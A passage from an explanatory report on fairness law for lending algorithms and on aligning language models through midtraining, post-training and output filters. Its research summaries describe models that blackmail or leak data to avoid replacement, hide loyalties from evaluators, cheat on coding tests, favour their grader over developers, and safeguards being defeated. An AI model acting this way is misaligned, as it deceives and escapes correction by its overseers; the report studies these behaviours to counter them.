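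*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), by Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, warned that courts could treat common fairness methods as unconstitutional racial classifications, and suggested following the cases on government contracts. Those cases allow a public body to use race-conscious remedies if it has evidence of specific past discrimination and the remedy matches it. A government lender could use this approach only if it could trace a disparity to discrimination it was responsible for. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court majority still recognized remedies for specific violations of the law as a legitimate purpose. Ordinary fairness methods would rarely qualify, because they close a statistical gap without establishing what caused it.

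Stricter readings of the law focus on the purpose of a correction. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate-impact laws themselves push employers to make decisions based on race, and that the Court would eventually have to decide whether this is constitutional. In July 2025 guidance to recipients of federal funds, the Justice Department treated neutral criteria as unlawful if an organization uses them as proxies to advantage or disadvantage people by race or sex. The guidance does not bind courts, but under it, removing the group label from a model's inputs may not be enough to make a correction lawful.

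### Credit after the new Regulation B

Until 2026, Regulation B supported disparate-impact claims in lending. Under its effects test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in a rule that was published on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21.

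The CFPB now interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, stresses that neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender intentionally uses them as proxies for protected characteristics. The official comment covers proxies meant to advantage people as well as those meant to disadvantage them. A strict regulator could apply it to a constrained model that rewards applicants for the language they speak at home. The lender could answer that its engineers limited a gap to avoid unjustified harm and never chose language as a criterion. Either way, the comment makes Lipton and colleagues' argument about proxies matter in legal practice.

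The rule also sharply limits the open use of group labels in special-purpose credit programs, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to offer to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. They can still use some other protected characteristics, such as age, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise have been refused credit because of that characteristic.

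Whether the rule is right depends on what the statute means. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and when such claims fit its purpose. The credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics, and the CFPB concluded that this wording doesn't reach unintended effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by an organization that opposes the rule, replies that Congress modeled the statute on *Griggs* and cites about 50 years of consistent interpretation by regulators and courts. The CFPB's textual argument is plausible, but its opponents have stronger evidence of what Congress intended.

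The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued in federal court in Washington in May 2026 to strike down the rule. The group argues that it conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB did not respond adequately to comments, and that the bureau's acting director lacked authority to issue the rule. The group did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Judges in other cases can still interpret the statute for themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

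After the change, disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home improvement loans, and under some state laws. Title VII also still contains a disparate-impact test for employers. A bank could therefore use the same score for mortgages and car loans and face a federal disparate-impact claim only over the mortgages.

The rule nonetheless leaves a lender making car loans with little reason under federal law to search for a less discriminatory model, while a race-conscious correction still risks a disparate-treatment claim. The rule also weakens a defense that a lender might base on *Ricci*, because a lender can hardly claim strong evidence that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability if the statute no longer creates such liability. The lender would have to rely on state law, which cannot authorize a correction that federal law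 forbids.

### State laws

State law is changing quickly. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of high-risk systems and adopt a risk management policy. The state delayed the act and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and companies' duties under it begin on January 1, 2027, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

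The new act covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Developers must document a system's intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations. A lender must tell applicants that it uses the technology, and within 30 days of an unfavorable decision it must explain the system's role. The applicant can then correct mistakes in her data and ask for a meaningful human review.

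Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the act drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and applies the state's existing discrimination laws instead. It divides liability between a system's developers and users according to their share of the fault. A developer is not liable if a customer causes discrimination by using the system in a way the developer did not intend. These provisions do not specify which statistical correction a bank should make. Human review may help with some errors that equal group statistics do not reveal, such as a debt wrongly listed in one applicant's file.

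The start date is not completely certain. The AI company xAI challenged the original act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The court suspended enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the act, and it did not decide whether the act was constitutional. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that xAI's challenge could still delay the replacement. The attorney general must also issue detailed rules by January 1. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups have asked him to revisit his proposed rules because they may conflict with existing laws and leave little time to comply.

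Texas requires proof of intent for discrimination claims under its AI law. Connecticut does not let employers defend a discriminatory decision by blaming automated technology, but its courts may count an employer's bias testing in the employer's favor. A national company may therefore have a reason to measure gaps in one state that it lacks in another.

### The European Union

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means putting a group at a particular disadvantage through a neutral rule, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Accuracy again does little to justify using the attribute itself. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let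 insurers set prices by sex when statistics supported doing so.

The EU also allows positive action, which means specific measures to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. The Court has limited how automatic such measures can be, mainly in cases about jobs for women:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman wherever women were under-represented.
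- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider each man's individual circumstances, which could tip the balance in his favor.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a sufficiently qualified candidate over a better-qualified one of the opposite sex.

A lower cutoff for one group resembles the rules the Court rejected, because it applies automatically and can favor an applicant with a worse score. A bank would have a better argument if it used group membership only to choose between applicants with nearly equal scores and had a person review each case. It would still have to persuade a court to extend the employment cases to lending.

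Measuring a gap can also be difficult in Europe, because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. However, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets providers of high-risk systems process this information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems that assess creditworthiness. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

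The exception suits pre- and in-processing better than post-processing. A provider could use ethnic data to reweigh its records or train under a fairness constraint, then delete the data and keep the model. But to apply separate cutoffs, the bank would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the cutoffs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. The exception also covers only data protection, so it does not turn direct discrimination into lawful positive action.

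In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. This would help a bank that buys its model from a vendor and wants to test for a gap among its own applicants. The proposal would also relax the condition from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The same package would delay the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

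### When a correction might be deceptive

US regulators have also objected that an undisclosed correction could mislead an AI system's users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, President Trump ordered it to explain when this prohibition overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC announced a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

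The law firm Steptoe sets out the reasoning. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so promise, openly or by implication, the best outputs the technology can reasonably produce. People have come to trust these systems. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. Users therefore expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward another goal without telling users may be deceiving them, whatever its motive.

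Complying with a state law is no defense under this theory. The FTC's main example was Colorado, where it argued that companies might alter outputs to avoid liability for disparate impact. It acknowledged the 2026 replacement but thought the new law raised many of the same concerns, because developers could still be liable for discrimination that arises when customers use their products. The FTC argued that federal law would override a state law to the extent that it required a company to deceive consumers.

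The FTC's proposal targets deliberate steering of a model's answers. Its example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The deception theory applies at any stage of intervention, so a developer could not avoid it by replacing a change in training with an undisclosed change to the outputs. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC excluded errors caused by the limits of the technology, although a company could still mislead people about how often they occur.

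Parts of the theory are conventional. Sayyed (2026), whose comments supported some of the proposal, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cited earlier cases about false claims. In one, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of falsely advertising its software as free of racial and gender bias. The disputed step is inferring a promise of unaltered accuracy from how companies market AI in general.

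Many critics reject the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the assumption contradicts more than a decade of research. Beaudet, writing for The Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of fine-tuning a facial recognition system to work equally well on black and white faces. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn recommendation system that favored men because they pursued jobs more aggressively, although they were not better qualified.

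The fairness research does not fully support either side. Enforcing equalized odds or demographic parity usually lowers accuracy when the recorded outcomes are reliable and the original model is good. But developers can sometimes choose a fairer model without losing accuracy, and when the recorded outcomes are biased, as in Defrance and colleagues' student data, a fairer model can be more accurate. The FTC's description fits a lender that secretly degrades a sound score much better than it fits a developer that fixes a system that works badly for some people.

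The ACLU also argues that users may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey discrimination laws, and that the FTC offered no evidence to the contrary. Expectations depend on who the user is. A bank that buys a score to comply with fair-lending rules may want a correction. A bank has a much stronger complaint if the vendor advertises the most accurate possible prediction of default and then secretly changes it.

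The ACLU argues that governments can regulate discriminatory decisions as conduct, such as when a model is used to decide who gets a job or a loan, but that the FTC would violate the First Amendment if it policed the viewpoints that developers build into a chatbot's answers. The FTC could respond that it targets only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That response is stronger when a company has made a specific promise about its product than when the FTC has to infer one.

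The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC objects that only Congress can displace these laws and that it has declined to do so. This goes a little too far, because a federal statute can override a conflicting state law even when Congress did not mention it. But the laws must conflict, and Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that a company could obey both by disclosing that it had adjusted its system to comply with Colorado's law. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs the purposes of the FTC Act, which is difficult if users know about the adjustment.

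Disclosure is therefore central to the proposal. The FTC wants it to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service would probably not be enough. It is less clear whether it would be enough for a company to state that it designs its outputs to comply with discrimination law. Colorado's act already requires developers to give their customers some relevant information, including a system's intended uses and limitations, but the people affected by the system's decisions might not see it.

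Disclosure would not solve the problem of disparate treatment. A bank that announces a lower cutoff for one racial group is no longer deceiving anyone, but it gives refused applicants from other groups evidence for a lawsuit. A lender that reweighed its data or chose the fairer of two equally accurate models could disclose this with less legal risk.

The proposal may have little direct legal force even if the FTC adopts it. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, according to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026). The FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a court that a particular company had misled people. The comment period closed on July 31, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal.

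## Aligning language models through data and training

Discrimination law has little bearing on whether a developer teaches a chatbot to refuse blackmail early or late in training, so the choice of stage depends mainly on what works, and researchers disagree about that. Some want to shape a model through the text it learns from before it is trained as an assistant. Others, including Ryan Steed and colleagues, who fine-tuned debiased language models in 2022, find that later training determines how the model behaves.

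Much of the dispute is about a technique called alignment midtraining. Developers write documents about how an AI system should behave, usually with the help of another model, and add them to the training data during midtraining. The documents look like articles, reports or stories instead of conversations with an assistant.

### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. It may then predict that an AI assistant acts like the AI systems in those texts, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

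Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, and they differed only in their training text about AI. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 percent of the total. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

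The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option always brings something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

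| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents worked equally well on new scenarios, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because their documents often show an AI considering and rejecting a harmful action, while the filtered text contains hardly any such decisions.

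All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on aligned documents. The early difference persisted, but post-training had not directly targeted the tested behavior. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, while the test questions concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. More targeted post-training might have closed the gap.

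After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents unexpectedly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Earlier exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training, but this experiment can't confirm it.

### Late documents and lost capability

Training each of these models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so few developers would retrain from scratch just to add better documents, but they may not need to. Tice and colleagues found that post-trained models made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time when the aligned documents were included throughout training, and 15.2 percent when they were added in a short extra stage at the end. Adding the documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, also gave most of the benefit with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

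The documents reduced the models' general ability somewhat. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47 percent when they were added late. Tice and colleagues consider this drop minor, but some tests showed larger ones. Including the documents throughout training lowered scores on school science questions from 85 to 74 percent, and adding them late lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53 to 47 percent. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of this was due to chance.

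Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no such drawback. They worked with models of 1.7 billion weights and had a narrower goal: to stop models from helping with harmful requests. They rewrote harmful passages in the training text to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. In some versions, they inserted a warning tag into harmful text. These changes began after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and until then the model trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout.

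Models averaged 37.2 percent on seven capability tests when the changes began immediately and 36.1 percent when they were trained on safe text only. Models in which the changes began earlier were also slightly more willing to help with harmless requests. Early intervention therefore does not have to make a model less capable, although these models were weak. None solved more than 8 percent of the school mathematics problems, so a loss of mathematical ability would have been hard to detect.

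### When should safety training begin?

Sam and colleagues found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base model (the model before post-training). With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those whose pretraining changed after the first 20 or 60 percent. This held before and after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

The clearest differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. Even harmless data like this can weaken a model's refusals during fine-tuning. Starting the changes about 20 percent of the way through pretraining protected best against this.

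The best starting point changed when the researchers used the warning tag to filter the model's output, generating ten continuations side by side and discarding the half most likely to lead to the tag. Starting the changes immediately then worked best, even after the mathematics fine-tuning, probably because the model needs a lot of training to learn which text deserves the tag. With early starts, filtering also made models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. Later starts did better against automated attacks on the models' refusals when filtering was used, but timing made no noticeable difference without it.

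Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning ordinary language before it learns about harm, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started training on safety documents earlier also trained on more of them, so the experiment changed both the timing and the number of documents. The number cannot fully explain the results, because models trained on more safety documents were not consistently safer.

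### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering alone did worse than adding good examples in both studies. Filtering is more promising when developers want a model not to know something. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

A keyword search flagged about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, while another used a small classifier to let harmless ones back in during the final phase of training. The classifier increased the total computation by less than 1 percent. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

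Researchers compared filtering harmful topics out of training data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of those topics. The two worked about equally well until the researchers fine-tuned the models to recover the harmful knowledge, as a hostile user might. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. This durability matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can retrain such a model or run it without an output filter.

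Filtering did not help when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking did help in that case, and combining the two methods protected against a wider range of attacks. But no combination withstood fine-tuning together with information supplied in the prompt. The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about the dangerous topics, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

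The effects of filtering training data last because later training has to teach the model facts it never learned, whereas a suppressed ability is still in the weights. But developers can't make a model honest by deleting every example of lying, because a model needs to understand deception to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore strong evidence for controlling a model's knowledge early in training, but weak evidence that early training can fix its motives.

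### Explaining a rule before demonstrating it

Examples of good behavior are often consistent with more than one reason for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had already trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art, fashion and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

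The researchers then tried a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The model can protect itself by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers midtrained two Qwen models on documents explaining why an AI should not act this way, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed the same principles. Harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither stage alone reduced them as much. Fine-tuning without midtraining, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent.

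The advantage of midtraining can shrink with more fine-tuning. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, one of the models did about as well without midtraining as with it. Both versions scored close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

Anthropic has used related methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. In a staged test where a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an employee, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, and alignment kept improving.

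Kutasov and colleagues also greatly reduced misbehavior through post-training. They first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in their tests, but this only lowered the misbehavior rate from 22 to 15 percent. Changing the answers to include more ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered it to about 1 percent. That dataset looked less like the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

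Explaining the reasons helped at both stages, so some of the apparent advantage of early training may come from better explanations. OpenAI has also reported broad gains from later training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for helpful and honest behavior in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the scenarios didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

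### Does the effect outlast later training?

Several groups have found that early gains fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. It compared one version trained on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another trained on misaligned documents and a third trained on neither. All three then underwent training to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

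On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version with aligned documents did best and the version with misaligned documents did worst, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, these two versions scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. On agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems that tempt the model to cheat, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggested that the documents may help mainly by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

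In a smaller experiment, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught compassion for animals to an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 77 percent on their test after training on documents, compared with 40 percent after training on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on only 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. The comparison also favored the documents, which contained about 27 times as many tokens on compassion. Brazilek and Seawell (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, reported that the loss of such values during post-training depends on the domain.

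A team at the University of Oxford trained models on documents based on a constitution. The models were less likely to blackmail people, but some other improvements were less persistent under pressure or when values conflicted.

### When 2 percent of the examples conflict

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed later training to conflict with the early documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, whose rules share the work among qualified crews regardless of price, or hire the cheapest crew.

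The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer, so the examples did not show which rule to follow. In new cases where the two rules conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, while a version midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. As with cheese, midtraining determined how the model generalized from ambiguous fine-tuning examples.

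The researchers next replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the answer was the cheapest crew even though the charter required a different one. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In the reverse experiment, making 2 percent of the examples favor the charter cut how often the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent.

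The 164 conflicting examples made up two percent of the data, but only they could distinguish the two motives, and they all pointed toward price. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well. Suppose a learner starts out 99 percent sure that the charter matters, and each conflicting example is ten times as likely if price matters instead. After two such examples the learner should be undecided, and after four the odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of price. Language models do not update exactly this way, but the calculation shows how 164 examples could outweigh a strong initial tendency.

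That explanation is incomplete. In another mixture, 10 percent of the examples favored the charter, 10 percent favored price, and the rest fit both. Because this evidence was balanced, the early documents should have determined the outcome, but they lost most of their effect.

More midtraining gave little protection. In tests with up to 1 billion midtraining tokens and several model sizes, the mix of fine-tuning examples usually mattered more. The conflicting examples also made the model follow the charter less and less as the price of the charter's crew rose. Without those examples, the model kept choosing that crew as it became more expensive.

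### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers can't demonstrate every situation a model will meet, so they hope that documents seen in midtraining will teach it to handle the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all favored the charter but involved only five of its seven rules. The models learned those five fully, with or without midtraining. Midtraining improved compliance with the other two rules, but not enough to make the models reliable. Compliance rose from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

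The gain also depended partly on worked examples inside the documents. In a separate test on a model with 12 billion weights, the full set of documents raised the rate at which the model followed the charter from 22 to 65 percent. With general descriptions in place of the worked examples, the rate reached only 37 percent. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach good behavior through description in situations too dangerous or unfamiliar to demonstrate.

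A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They fine-tuned models on code that used four of its unusual rules and left out four others. The models got better at the demonstrated rules but followed the omitted ones less often than before fine-tuning.

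Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining too. With ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous crew assignments, midtraining made a Gemma model with 26 billion weights follow the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, the difference was only 8 points, and both models chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. This may be because comparing prices is simpler than applying the charter, and reinforcement learning may favor the simpler method when both give the right answer.

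That comparison used models that answered without written reasoning. When the model reasoned first, midtraining gave a moderate improvement, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still hired the cheapest crew.

### Preparing a model for bad examples

If a few bad examples can undo early training, developers could try to teach a model in advance how to interpret them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token, in which AI systems may misbehave so that researchers can study them. The team then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the mode switched on, and tested it with the mode off.

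The method reduced risky advice from 49 to 21 percent and broader misbehavior from 41 to 17 percent, compared with a model given the same fine-tuning without the special documents. The model still picked up harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, like answering in German. But the results did not hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Prompts similar to the fine-tuning prompts could also bring back the bad behavior when the mode was off.

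A simpler post-training method worked at least as well. During fine-tuning, the researchers told the model it was an assistant that gives dangerous advice, then left out that instruction during testing. This produced less risky advice than the midtraining method and about the same amount of broader misbehavior.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what happened after the early documents:

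| Study | Later training | Effect of the early documents |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Examples of the same principles | Harmful actions fell to 5–7%, far below either stage alone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewards for harmless behavior | Lasted |
| Tice and colleagues | General conversations, with safety examples about other risks | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without them |
| OpenAI | Reasoning practice, no safety training | Smaller on similar questions, no clear effect on agent tasks |
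| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Unrelated instructions | Advantage gone after 5,000 examples |
| Baines and colleagues | Ambiguous examples, 2% conflicting | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |

Early documents helped most when later training supported the same behavior, and conflicting examples largely overrode them. The results are harder to reconcile when later training had little to do with the early documents, because the effect lasted in one study and faded in two others.

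The choice of test explains part of that difference. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the order of Tice and colleagues' results on the same two-option questions, and the effect disappeared only on tasks that looked less like the documents. The small models in *Alignment Pretraining* could not have done those tasks, so Tice and colleagues could not have detected the problem. Training on documents may more easily change a model's answers about what an AI would do than its own behavior as an agent. Li and colleagues did improve behavior in agent tasks, but after training on documents they also fine-tuned their models on the same principles.

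The amount of early training may also matter. In the main experiment of *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with OpenAI's 340 million and about 5 million in the animal study. But the effect survived when they used only 500 million tokens near the end. A larger model doesn't guarantee a better result, since the quarantine method worked at 120 billion weights but not reliably at 550 billion.

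Baines and colleagues used one main invented setting and usually trained each model only once. They also acknowledged that leading developers may have better methods. Anthropic's evidence comes from models closer to those people use, but outsiders can't repeat most of it without the company's data and training system.

Developers need to know whether real post-training looks more like Li and colleagues' consistent examples or the conflicting ones in the charter experiment. Large training programs probably contain some of both. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and did not claim that the methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. The evidence supports using early documents to strengthen sound post-training, but not to make up for post-training that rewards the wrong behavior.

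### Learning to please the grader

Post-training can reward the wrong behavior without anyone noticing. The reward in reinforcement learning comes from a grader, usually an automated program. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, nobody can tell from the results which of the two the model has learned.

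In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers by changing what it believed about both. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise when the leadership prefers honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

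The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of this belief had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of this trend varied.

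Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

These versions of o3 lacked safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. This makes the exact percentages harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger in the late version.

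A model that seeks reward can do well on an alignment test because it recognizes what the test rewards. It may then behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it, or when the grader makes mistakes. Developers usually respond to bad behavior by training on more examples of it, but this may only teach the model more about what graders reward. Documents used early in training could cause a similar problem. OpenAI's midtraining researchers warned that text about AI safety might help a model recognize when it is being tested, so its scores could improve without its behavior improving elsewhere.

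## Aligning language models through output filters

Developers who cannot be sure what a model learned in training can still check its answers with an output filter, usually a smaller language model trained to recognize a few kinds of harm. Because the filter is separate from the model, it can block an answer regardless of why the model wrote it.

Supporters also value this separation for practical reasons. Engineers can test a filter on stored conversations, or run it on live traffic without blocking anything to count false alarms. They can make it stricter by lowering a threshold, and retrain it without retraining the main model. About three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier against a newly reported technique for defeating its safeguards. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back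 with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

A developer can also filter the same model differently for different users, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for biology and cybersecurity than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

### How a filter reads an answer

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. In the rules on chemical weapons, for example, the filter should allow an explanation of high school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They turned the rules into a filter in three steps:

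1. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers that cover the rules.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and adds attempts to trick the model.
3. Engineers train one classifier on the questions and another on the answers, along with many harmless conversations.

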